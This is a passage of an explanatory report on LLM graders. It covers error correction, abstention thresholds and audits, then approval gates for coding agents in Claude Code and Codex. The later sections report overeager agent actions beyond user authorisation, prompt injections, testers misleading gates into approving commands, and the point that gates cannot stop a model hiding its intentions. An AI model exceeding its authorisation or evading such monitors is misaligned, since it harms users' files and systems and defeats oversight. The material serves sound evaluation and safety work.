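√[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² × *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*² × *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁ ] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Here *p* is the observed pass rate, *θ* is the corrected rate, *n* is the number of graded items, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of labelled bad and good items. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the margin of error for a 95% confidence interval.

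With 1,000 graded answers and 100 human labels of each kind, the corrected rate in the example is 50% ± 10 points. The raw rate with an ordinary interval would be 60% ± 3 points, which excludes the true rate. Grading an unlimited number of answers would only reduce the corrected rate's margin from 10 points to 9, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human labels. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 640 labels in total, even with unlimited grading.

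How the team divides its labels between good and bad items also matters. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each, estimating the error rates, and then choosing the rest so that:

*m*₀ / *m*₁ ≈ (1/*p* − 1) × √[(1 − *q*₀)/(1 − *q*₁)]

With 200 labels, this gives about 107 bad items and 93 good ones when the pass rate is 60%, and 60 bad and 140 good when it is 80%. The kind of item that is more common, or that the grader gets wrong more often, needs more labels. A team that tried several graders or prompts should also estimate the final error rates on labels it didn't use to choose between them, because otherwise the winner will look better than it is.

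Sometimes it is better to use human labels alone. If the team in the example reported the pass rate from 200 randomly chosen answers labelled by people, the margin would be 7 points instead of 10. Under the condition Lee and colleagues derive, a grader that is equally accurate on good and bad items must be right at least 85% of the time before correcting its pass rate can beat using the same number of human labels directly. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

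### Combining human labels with verdicts

Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the human labels and uses the grader only to reduce the noise:

estimate = human pass rate on the labelled sample + weight × (grader's pass rate on all items − grader's pass rate on the labelled sample)

Suppose people pass 52% of a random sample, and the grader passes 62% of the same sample but 60% of all items. The sample seems slightly better than average, so giving the grader's two-point difference a weight of 0.5 lowers the estimate from 52% to 51%. For a poor grader, the best weight is close to zero, and the estimate is almost the same as the human pass rate. Divekar and Majumder labelled as few as 30 searches and had Claude 3 Sonnet grade 3,000 more, which reduced the standard error from 4.5 points to 3.7.

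This method needs labelled items that represent the current work. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works if the labelled set has a different share of good items, as long as the grader's error rates stay the same. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found a similar trade-off with a method that recalibrates scores before averaging them. That method needed fewer labels than Rogan–Gladen, but its estimates were off by up to 14 points when the labelled set had the wrong mix of good and bad items, while the Rogan–Gladen estimates were off by less than 1 point on average.

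### Testing whether the work is good enough

A team may only need to know whether the share of bad work is below a limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn this into a statistical test. They first calculate the rejection rate that the grader would produce if the work were exactly at the limit:

false rejection rate + (catch rate − false rejection rate) × limit

If the limit is 10% bad work, a grader with a catch rate of 90% and a false rejection rate of 5% rejects 13.5% of items at that limit. The team then subtracts a margin for the same three kinds of uncertainty as above. If the team has graded 10,000 items and measured the error rates on 100 bad items and 400 good ones, the margin is about 1.8 points. The work passes only if the grader rejects fewer than 11.7% of the items, which corresponds to about 7.9% bad work. The chance of approving work that is over the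 limit is then about 5%.

If the team knew the error rates exactly, work with up to about 9.3% bad items could pass. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate those rates the "oracle gap", and more labels would narrow it. Their guarantee is an approximation that becomes unreliable with very few labels or very rare faults.

### When the correction fails

The correction is unreliable when the team has few examples of bad work. Ravikumar had three labels for invented items in the film catalogue, so the measured catch rate could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The corrected share of invented films came out below zero for three of the four models.

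The formula also fails when the grader almost never rejects anything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a gate that flagged nothing in a batch where people confirmed 23 defects. When the rejection rate is zero, the formula gives a defect rate of zero or less whatever the true rate is, so only human labels can reveal the problem.

The formula divides by *J*, so a low *J* magnifies every error in the grader's measured rates. Suppose the grader in the earlier example, whose *J* is 0.6, catches 60% of a new model's bad answers, not the measured 70%. If half of the answers are good, it will pass 65% of them instead of the expected 60%, and the formula will estimate that 58% are good. The 5-point error in the pass rate becomes an 8-point error in the estimate.

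This happens in practice, because a grader's error rates depend on whose work it judges. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three judges decide whether patches from 35 coding agents fixed real software problems, and compared the verdicts with test results. The agents included 20 pairs of older and newer versions. The judges wrongly passed a larger share of the failed patches from more capable agents. When Li corrected each new version's pass rate with error rates measured on the old version, the average error in the comparison rose from 3.8 points to 19.5.

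Some of that increase would happen even with stable judges, since the correction also magnifies random noise. But Fiedler found the same problem in a case where the grader's error rates clearly differed. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of two judges put Gemma 12 to 13 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 22 to 33 points behind, and none of the confidence intervals included the true difference.

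With separate labels for each model, prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at 13 to 15 points. Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each model and weakening the conclusion if the values are low or far apart. To compare versions, Li recommends labelling both versions' current outputs on the same tasks. A judge adds little to such an audit, narrowing the interval by only 5% with 80 labelled tasks.

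### Abstaining when the grader is unsure

None of these corrections prevents a wrong verdict. A grader can give fewer wrong verdicts by abstaining when it is unsure and leaving the item to a person, but it is hard to choose how sure it must be to give a verdict. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) sets this threshold so that the share of wrong verdicts among those the grader gives stays below a chosen limit. The basic form of the method has five steps.

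1. Collect a calibration set of items with trusted labels, drawn from the same kind of work that the grader will see.
2. Have the grader judge each item, and calculate its uncertainty from the probabilities of the words "True" and "False".
3. For each possible uncertainty threshold, count the verdicts that the grader would keep and how many of them are wrong.
4. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate, using a standard method called Clopper–Pearson.
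5. Choose the threshold that keeps the most verdicts while the bound stays within the limit.

The bound allows for luck in a small sample. If 20 of 200 kept verdicts are wrong, the measured error rate is 10%, but the 95% upper bound is about 14%. If 200 of 2,000 are wrong, the bound is about 11%. Even if none are wrong, the team needs 59 kept verdicts to show that the error rate is below 5%.

Badshah and colleagues have an unsure grader judge again before it can abstain. The system first searches the web and adds the top three results to the prompt, and it applies a separate threshold to the new verdict.

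The experiments covered four small open models as judges of answers to factual questions, with 2,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. Half of each set was used for calibration and half for testing, and the split was repeated 100 times. The average error rate stayed within the limit for every judge and benchmark. The table shows the share of items that one judge, Qwen3-14B, would have sent to people when judging answers from Qwen3-8B.

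| Benchmark | 5% error limit | 10% error limit | 15% error limit | 20% error limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 79% | 22% | 2% | 0% |
| PopQA | 81% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| HotpotQA | 98% | 74% | 36% | 14% |
| Natural Questions | 100% | 95% | 44% | 19% |

With search, this judge assessed about 86% of the TriviaQA answers correctly, so it could keep every verdict under a 20% error limit. Under a 5% limit, people would have had to check most of the answers on every benchmark. The judge also abstained more often on answers from a stronger model, Llama 3.1 70B, which raised the share sent to people from 14% to 47% on HotpotQA with a 20% limit. More capable judges would probably leave fewer answers for people to check.

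Search raised the share of verdicts that the judge Qwen3-8B kept from 7% to 82% on Natural Questions with a 20% limit. A better measure of uncertainty also helped. Training an add-on to predict whether a verdict was right raised the share kept from 4% to 44% on HotpotQA with a 10% limit.

The judge stayed within the limit when the calibration set was cut from 1,000 items to 200, but it had to abstain more. On HotpotQA with a 20% limit, Qwen3-8B kept 55% of its verdicts, down from 74%.

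### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee holds only while new items resemble the calibration set. Changing the judge, the task or the model that writes the answers requires new labels. Changes in search results could also invalidate the guarantee, but when Badshah and colleagues repeated the searches three months later, the error rates stayed within the limits even though most of the top results had changed.

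The proof also covers only thresholds chosen in advance. The procedure searches through many pairs of thresholds on the same labelled items, so it can pick a pair that looks good by luck. Badshah and colleagues provide a stricter version that accounts for this. In their experiments, another LLM produced the "trusted" labels by comparing each answer with a reference. Nobody reviewed the items on which the judge abstained, so the error rate of the whole system, including human reviewers, is unknown.

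The most serious weakness for a grader whose job is to reject is that the limit covers wrong passes and wrong rejections together. Suppose a grader keeps 1,000 verdicts, passing 920 good items and 60 bad ones and rejecting 20 bad ones. It meets a 10% limit because 6% of its verdicts are wrong, but it has caught only 20 of the 80 bad items. A team worried about false acceptances can calculate the bound for passes alone, which limits the share of passed items that are bad.

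### Auditing both passes and rejections

All these methods depend on labels, and the choice of items to label can distort the result. Many teams look only at rejections, because authors complain about them. This can show how many rejections were mistakes, but an audit also has to sample approvals to estimate how much bad work got through.

Suppose a grader has passed 9,000 items and rejected 1,000. A simple random sample of 400 would contain only about 40 rejections, so the team draws 200 items from each group.

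| | Passed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Items sampled | 200 | 200 |
| Bad items in the sample | 6 | 120 |
| Estimated bad items in the whole group | 270 | 600 |

The team must scale each sample up to the size of its group before calculating the error rates. The estimated catch rate is then 600 out of 870, or 69%, and the false rejection rate is 400 out of 9,130, or 4%. Without scaling, the catch rate would appear to be 120 out of 126, or 95%, and the false rejection rate 29%.

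The catch rate is still uncertain because it depends heavily on the six bad items among the passes. The true rate could be from about 51% to 86%, allowing for chance in that number alone. Labelling more passed items would narrow this range much more than labelling more rejected ones.

A full audit could follow these steps.

1. Write down what counts as bad work and what each kind of mistake costs, and record the versions of the model, prompt and rubric.
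2. Draw random samples from the passes and the rejections, and note what share of each group they represent.
3. Have people label the items without seeing the grader's verdict, and have a second person label some of them independently.
4. Scale up the results, and calculate both error rates with confidence intervals, separately for each important type of work and each model that produces it.
5. Label some extra items with scores close to the threshold.
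6. Adjust the threshold if necessary, then check the new one on freshly labelled items.

Hiding the judge's verdict from human labellers matters because seeing it may influence their labels. Ravikumar's labelling form displayed the verdict. Relabelling 59 items with the verdict hidden gave the same result for 95%, but the candidate matches on the form had also changed, so the check couldn't rule out that the verdict had influenced the original labels.

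The trusted labels can be wrong too, even when they come from running tests. Li therefore had a separate model re-examine patches that failed the tests but were accepted by most judges, patches that passed the tests but were rejected by most judges, and some patches on which the judges and the tests agreed. Checking only the disagreements would miss patches that the judges and the tests both got wrong.

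The extra items near the threshold show whether the threshold is in the right place. For the payment system, about 5% of the changes with scores close to the threshold should be bad. If 20% are bad, the reviewer is passing changes it should reject, and the team should lower the threshold. If only 1% are bad, the reviewer is rejecting changes that would cost less to pass than to reject, and the team should raise it. An anchor set can't replace this check, because it shows whether the grader has changed but not whether the incoming work has become harder to judge.

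## Approval gates for the actions of AI agents

Coding agents run commands on real computers, where a mistake can delete files, publish private code or break a live service. The usual safeguard is to ask the user before each risky action. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of these requests. We would expect a rate this high from approval fatigue, in which people see so many requests that they stop checking them, but it doesn't prove that users are careless, since most requests are harmless.

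Many users also avoid some or all approval requests. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python", even though such a command can do almost anything.

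An approval gate replaces most of these requests with a model's verdict. Anthropic released a preview of auto mode in March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026), and OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex a month later. By November, interactive sessions on every Claude Code plan started in auto mode by default (*Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, 2026).

### What the gates check

Auto mode allows read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder without checking them, and Auto-review examines only actions that need permission to go beyond the sandbox. The table draws on Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* and OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

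| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence the gate receives | The user's messages, the agent's commands and the project's written instructions | The user's messages, the agent's commands and visible messages, and the output of earlier commands |
| Message to the agent after a denial | Usually just "Blocked by classifier" | The reason, with an instruction to find a safer way or ask the user |
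| Limit on denials | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| At the limit | Claude Code goes back to asking the user | Codex stops its current turn |

Anthropic withholds the agent's own messages so that the agent can't argue the gate into approving. It withholds command output because files and web pages may contain prompt injections, which are text planted to hijack the agent. When Anthropic included this material, the gate did worse on overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. Withholding the user's messages as well produced the fewest false acceptances, but the gate then blocked actions that the user had plainly asked for.

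Auto mode's gate doesn't see tool output, so if an agent looks up a list of jobs and then cancels job 123, the gate can't check whose job it is. OpenAI's reviewer can read the list and run read-only checks of its own, but it also reads more text that an attacker could have written.

OpenAI designed its reviewer to block mainly serious harm, such as sending secrets to untrusted destinations, searching for credentials, weakening security or causing irreversible damage. Auto mode blocks a longer and more specific list of actions, including deploying to production and merging a pull request that no person has approved.

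In auto mode, the user can authorise most actions on the list by naming them. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, "force-push this branch" authorises the agent to overwrite that branch's history, but "clean up the repo" does not. A hard rule against leaking data applies whatever the user says.

### Anthropic's error rates

In auto mode's two-stage check, described in the first section, the model reasons only about actions that a fast filter has flagged. This second stage can release a flagged action but can't block one that the filter passed, so it can reduce false rejections but not false acceptances.

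The full gate's March 2026 false rejection rate of 0.4% comes from 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents. Its false acceptance rate of 17% comes from only 52 real overeager actions, of which it passed about nine, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The 52 came from sessions where an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it later, so they don't include dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The gate also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

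In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the gate detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission for a force push.

These rates are for an early version of the gate. Anthropic has since moved it from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 and added many kinds of action to the block list. Claude Code now also reports to the gate whether a project has unsaved changes before running a command that could discard them.

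Some of the changes came from outside testing by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened the gate against the ones that worked. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

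### Paid testers against the gate

Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but arguably worse for people who reviewed every action carefully. In August, it published a study of how carefully people review.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode's approval gate blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six that the gate missed, so using both would have caught 943.

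Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The gate's catch rate did not change with the length of the session. Fatigue may explain the testers' decline, but those who got through 50 requests could also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

Anthropic ran this study on its own product. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose if a command deleted the files. Developers protecting their own code might catch far more than 13.6%. Low stakes explain the decline less well, because they were just as low at the start of the session. The study also reports only catch rates, so it doesn't show how many harmless commands the testers or the gate would have rejected.

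Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model judged that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and some choose manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look more dangerous than it is. For example, *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode when he works on production systems.

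### When harmful actions are rare

Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of agent actions that are harmful, so suppose that one in 1,000 is. The table shows what four gates would do with 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful.

| Gate | Harmful actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Approval rate | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode's March error rates | 83 | 400 | 99.5% | 17% |
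| Blocks the same number at random | 0 or 1 | About 483 | 99.5% | 0.1% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | – |
| Makes no mistakes | 100 | 0 | 99.9% | 100% |

At the March error rates, only 83 of the 483 blocks (17%) are correct. Harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so even a 0.4% false rejection rate produces more false blocks than there are harmful actions. The first section described this effect of a low base rate. Catching all 100 harmful actions would raise the share of correct blocks only to 20%, whereas cutting the false rejection rate to 0.1% would raise it to 45%.

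The gate is still useful. About 1 in 5,900 of the actions that run is harmful, compared with 1 in 1,000 of those proposed. A false block usually just makes the agent retry once, so under the cost rule in the previous section, preventing one disaster can justify many false blocks.

The gates in the top two rows have the same approval rate, but one catches 83% of the harmful actions and the other catches almost none. A 99% approval rate therefore doesn't show that a gate is accurate, or that it is lenient, since even a perfect gate would approve 99.9% of these actions. But if 5% of the actions were harmful, a gate that approved 99% would let through at least four-fifths of the harmful ones.

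Counting denials has the same weakness. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included a denial, which Vorwerck calls evidence that the gate is doing real work. But at a 0.4% false rejection rate, a session in which 26 harmless actions reach the gate has about a 10% chance of at least one false block, so Gusto could have seen the same figure even if no action was harmful.

### OpenAI's figures

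In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, 720 would have needed manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so users were interrupted 3 times instead of 720. The snapshot doesn't measure how many of these approvals and denials were mistakes.

Trębacz and colleagues also report a 99.1% approval rate on a larger sample of requests, which they compared with users' own approvals. If users approve too readily, some of the 0.9% that Auto-review denied may have been dangerous.

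Trębacz and colleagues measured safety on synthetic cases because real traffic contains few dangerous actions. Auto-review caught 90.3% of the overeager actions. It caught 99.3% of the prompt injections that tried to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data, but 90.2% when the set also included destructive deletions and data tampering. The team says that Auto-review allowed most of the extra cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed.

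OpenAI measured the 90.3% on synthetic cases. Anthropic's auto mode caught 83% of overeager actions in March, but on a small set of real cases, so the two figures don't show that Auto-review is better.

OpenAI reports that human and automated testers found ways to mislead its Auto-review gate into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system to offer firm guarantees, and they say it can't be relied on to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check.

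Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to compare the two products. The evaluator ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

Most of this difference comes from the agents rather than the gates. With no gate, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models on average, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% succeeded with no gate, and Auto-review cut that rate by about 70%. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test.

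### Ambiguous requests

Independent researchers have found much higher error rates on tasks where the user's request leaves the limits unclear. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 such tasks, including cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The agent proposed 253 actions that would change something. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user was entitled to change.

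This is partly because 37% of the 253 actions were file edits inside the project, which skip the gate. But even among the 160 actions the gate checked, it passed 70% of the bad ones and blocked 32% of the good ones. Ji and colleagues say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues repeated the 128 tasks with later versions of Claude Code and Codex, and with Qwen Code, a similar agent. Claude Code's gate approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked 37% of the authorised ones. The figures were 93% and 10% for Codex, and 80% and 31% for Qwen Code. Codex and Qwen Code therefore blocked a larger share of the authorised actions than of the out-of-scope ones. None of the three gates showed a statistically significant ability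 to tell the two apart.

The gates often lacked the information needed to judge whether an action was allowed. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files from a set of experiments. The benchmark allows the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't include this limit. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in the output of earlier commands.

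Yang, Zhou and colleagues then added the missing rule to each request and had the gates judge the same actions again.

| Gate | Out-of-scope actions approved, without and with the rule | Authorised actions blocked, without and with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67%, then 8% | 42%, then 2% |
| Codex | 92%, then 20–26% | 10%, then 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80%, then 20% | 29%, then 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, so the gates got better at telling in-scope actions from out-of-scope ones rather than just becoming stricter. The exact figures are uncertain because Claude Code's gate judged only 24 out-of-scope actions, and with the original requests it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them in three runs. The added rules came from the benchmark's own answers, so they were complete and correct, which real users' instructions rarely are.

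Using a stronger model did not make up for the lack of the rule. With a more capable model, Codex's gate missed 82 of its 84 out-of-scope actions, up from 77, and Qwen Code's missed 26 of 35, up from 25. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 with Claude Opus 5.5, but only because that model refused every second-stage request and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, its false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

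The researchers also tested whether command output helps, a point on which the designs of auto mode and Auto-review differ. They had nine models judge the same actions under a common procedure. Adding the output left the miss rate at about 60% without the rule, but cut it from 9% to 2% with the rule. A gate needs information about both what the user permits and what the command will affect, because output showing that a file belongs to a colleague doesn't help if nobody has said that colleagues' files are off limits.

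Codex's gate still approved some actions that it had rated as poorly authorised by the user. In one run with the rules in place, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions that rating. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because the damage would be small or reversible. The benchmark counts these approvals as mistakes, but some of them reflect a different standard, because OpenAI built Auto-review to stop serious harm.

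Stating the rules in the requests also changed the agents' behaviour. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the rules stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action.

### Clearer rules and observed effects

The wording of a gate's rules also matters. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested models that give a probability for each rule without writing any text. With one-sentence rules, Jev 1.14 caught 89.3% of rule violations but interrupted 30.6% of 252 harmless actions. Its false alarm rate for a single rule was only 2.5%, but it checked 23 rules at once, and one false alarm is enough to interrupt an action.

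Adding examples of what each rule does and doesn't cover raised the catch rate to 98.2% and cut interruptions to 4.8%. All 23 models in this comparison caught more violations with the examples. The strongest models did about as well when the examples described the operations without naming specific commands, so they weren't just matching words.

Beno's result seems to conflict with the RAND tests, in which a more detailed rubric made graders much worse. But a model rewrote that rubric, whereas Beno's examples stated limits that the labellers had used and the short rules had left out. An independent test on real actions would be more convincing, because Beno works for a company that makes an approval gate, and AI models wrote and labelled the test actions.

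Even a clear rule may not help if the text of a command doesn't show what it will do. For example, "make clean" runs instructions stored in a project file. Those instructions may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a gate called Caper that judges a command by its effects.

1. Caper saves a copy of the agent's working environment, which has no access to the internet.
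2. It runs the command there and records file changes, attempts to connect to the network and any reading of secrets.
3. A model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request.
4. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. If not, it restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

Of 682 tasks with hidden dangers, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems. Of 102 tasks where the harm lay inside a program that the command called, 7.8% ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% with the existing systems. Each of these 102 tasks also had a harmless version with the same command, and Caper blocked only 1% of the harmless versions.

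Auto mode was one of the six systems, but Wu and colleagues ran it with an OpenAI model as the gate, so the result doesn't measure the product Anthropic ships. Caper can't undo anything that leaves the environment, such as an email or a change to an online database. It therefore suits local work better than deployments.

### Returning control to a person

After a denial, both products let the agent look for a safer way to do the task, but they limit denials so that it can't keep trying indefinitely. If the gate's errors were random, these limits would rarely interrupt harmless work. At a 0.4% false rejection rate, the gate would have about a 1 in 16 million chance of blocking three particular harmless actions in a row. Three blocks in a row therefore suggest that the agent keeps attempting something dangerous or that the gate keeps making the same mistake. According to Anthropic, repeated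 blocks usually mean that the gate lacks information about the user's systems, which the user can fix by listing trusted repositories and services.

The limits offer less protection against harmful actions. If a gate wrongly approves 17% of harmful actions and its errors are random, an agent that makes three harmful attempts has a 43% chance of getting at least one through (see the section on resubmission).

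When Claude Code reaches its limit, it asks the user about the next action and returns to auto mode if the user approves. In March, Claude Code ended unattended runs at the limit, but it now skips the blocked action and keeps working. Codex stops its turn instead. Users of both products can have the agent retry a specific action that the gate denied. In Codex, the retry still goes through Auto-review, which can deny it again.

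Sending more decisions to a person doesn't always make an agent safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this with 125 labelled actions and simulated reviewers, whose chance of missing a dangerous action depends on how many requests they have already handled. The paper assumes this effect rather than demonstrating it, but the decline among Anthropic's testers suggests the assumption is reasonable. If the assumption is correct, every unnecessary request makes the user a little more likely to approve a dangerous one later.

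Users can instead review only a few kinds of action themselves. Claude Code lets them require an approval prompt before particular commands, such as pushing code to a shared repository, and leave the rest to auto mode. Engineers at Nuro and Garner Health, two of the companies Vorwerck interviewed, make an exception for work that reaches other people. One goes back to manual approval when the agent reviews a colleague's pull request, and the other has told auto mode not to approve messages and emails.
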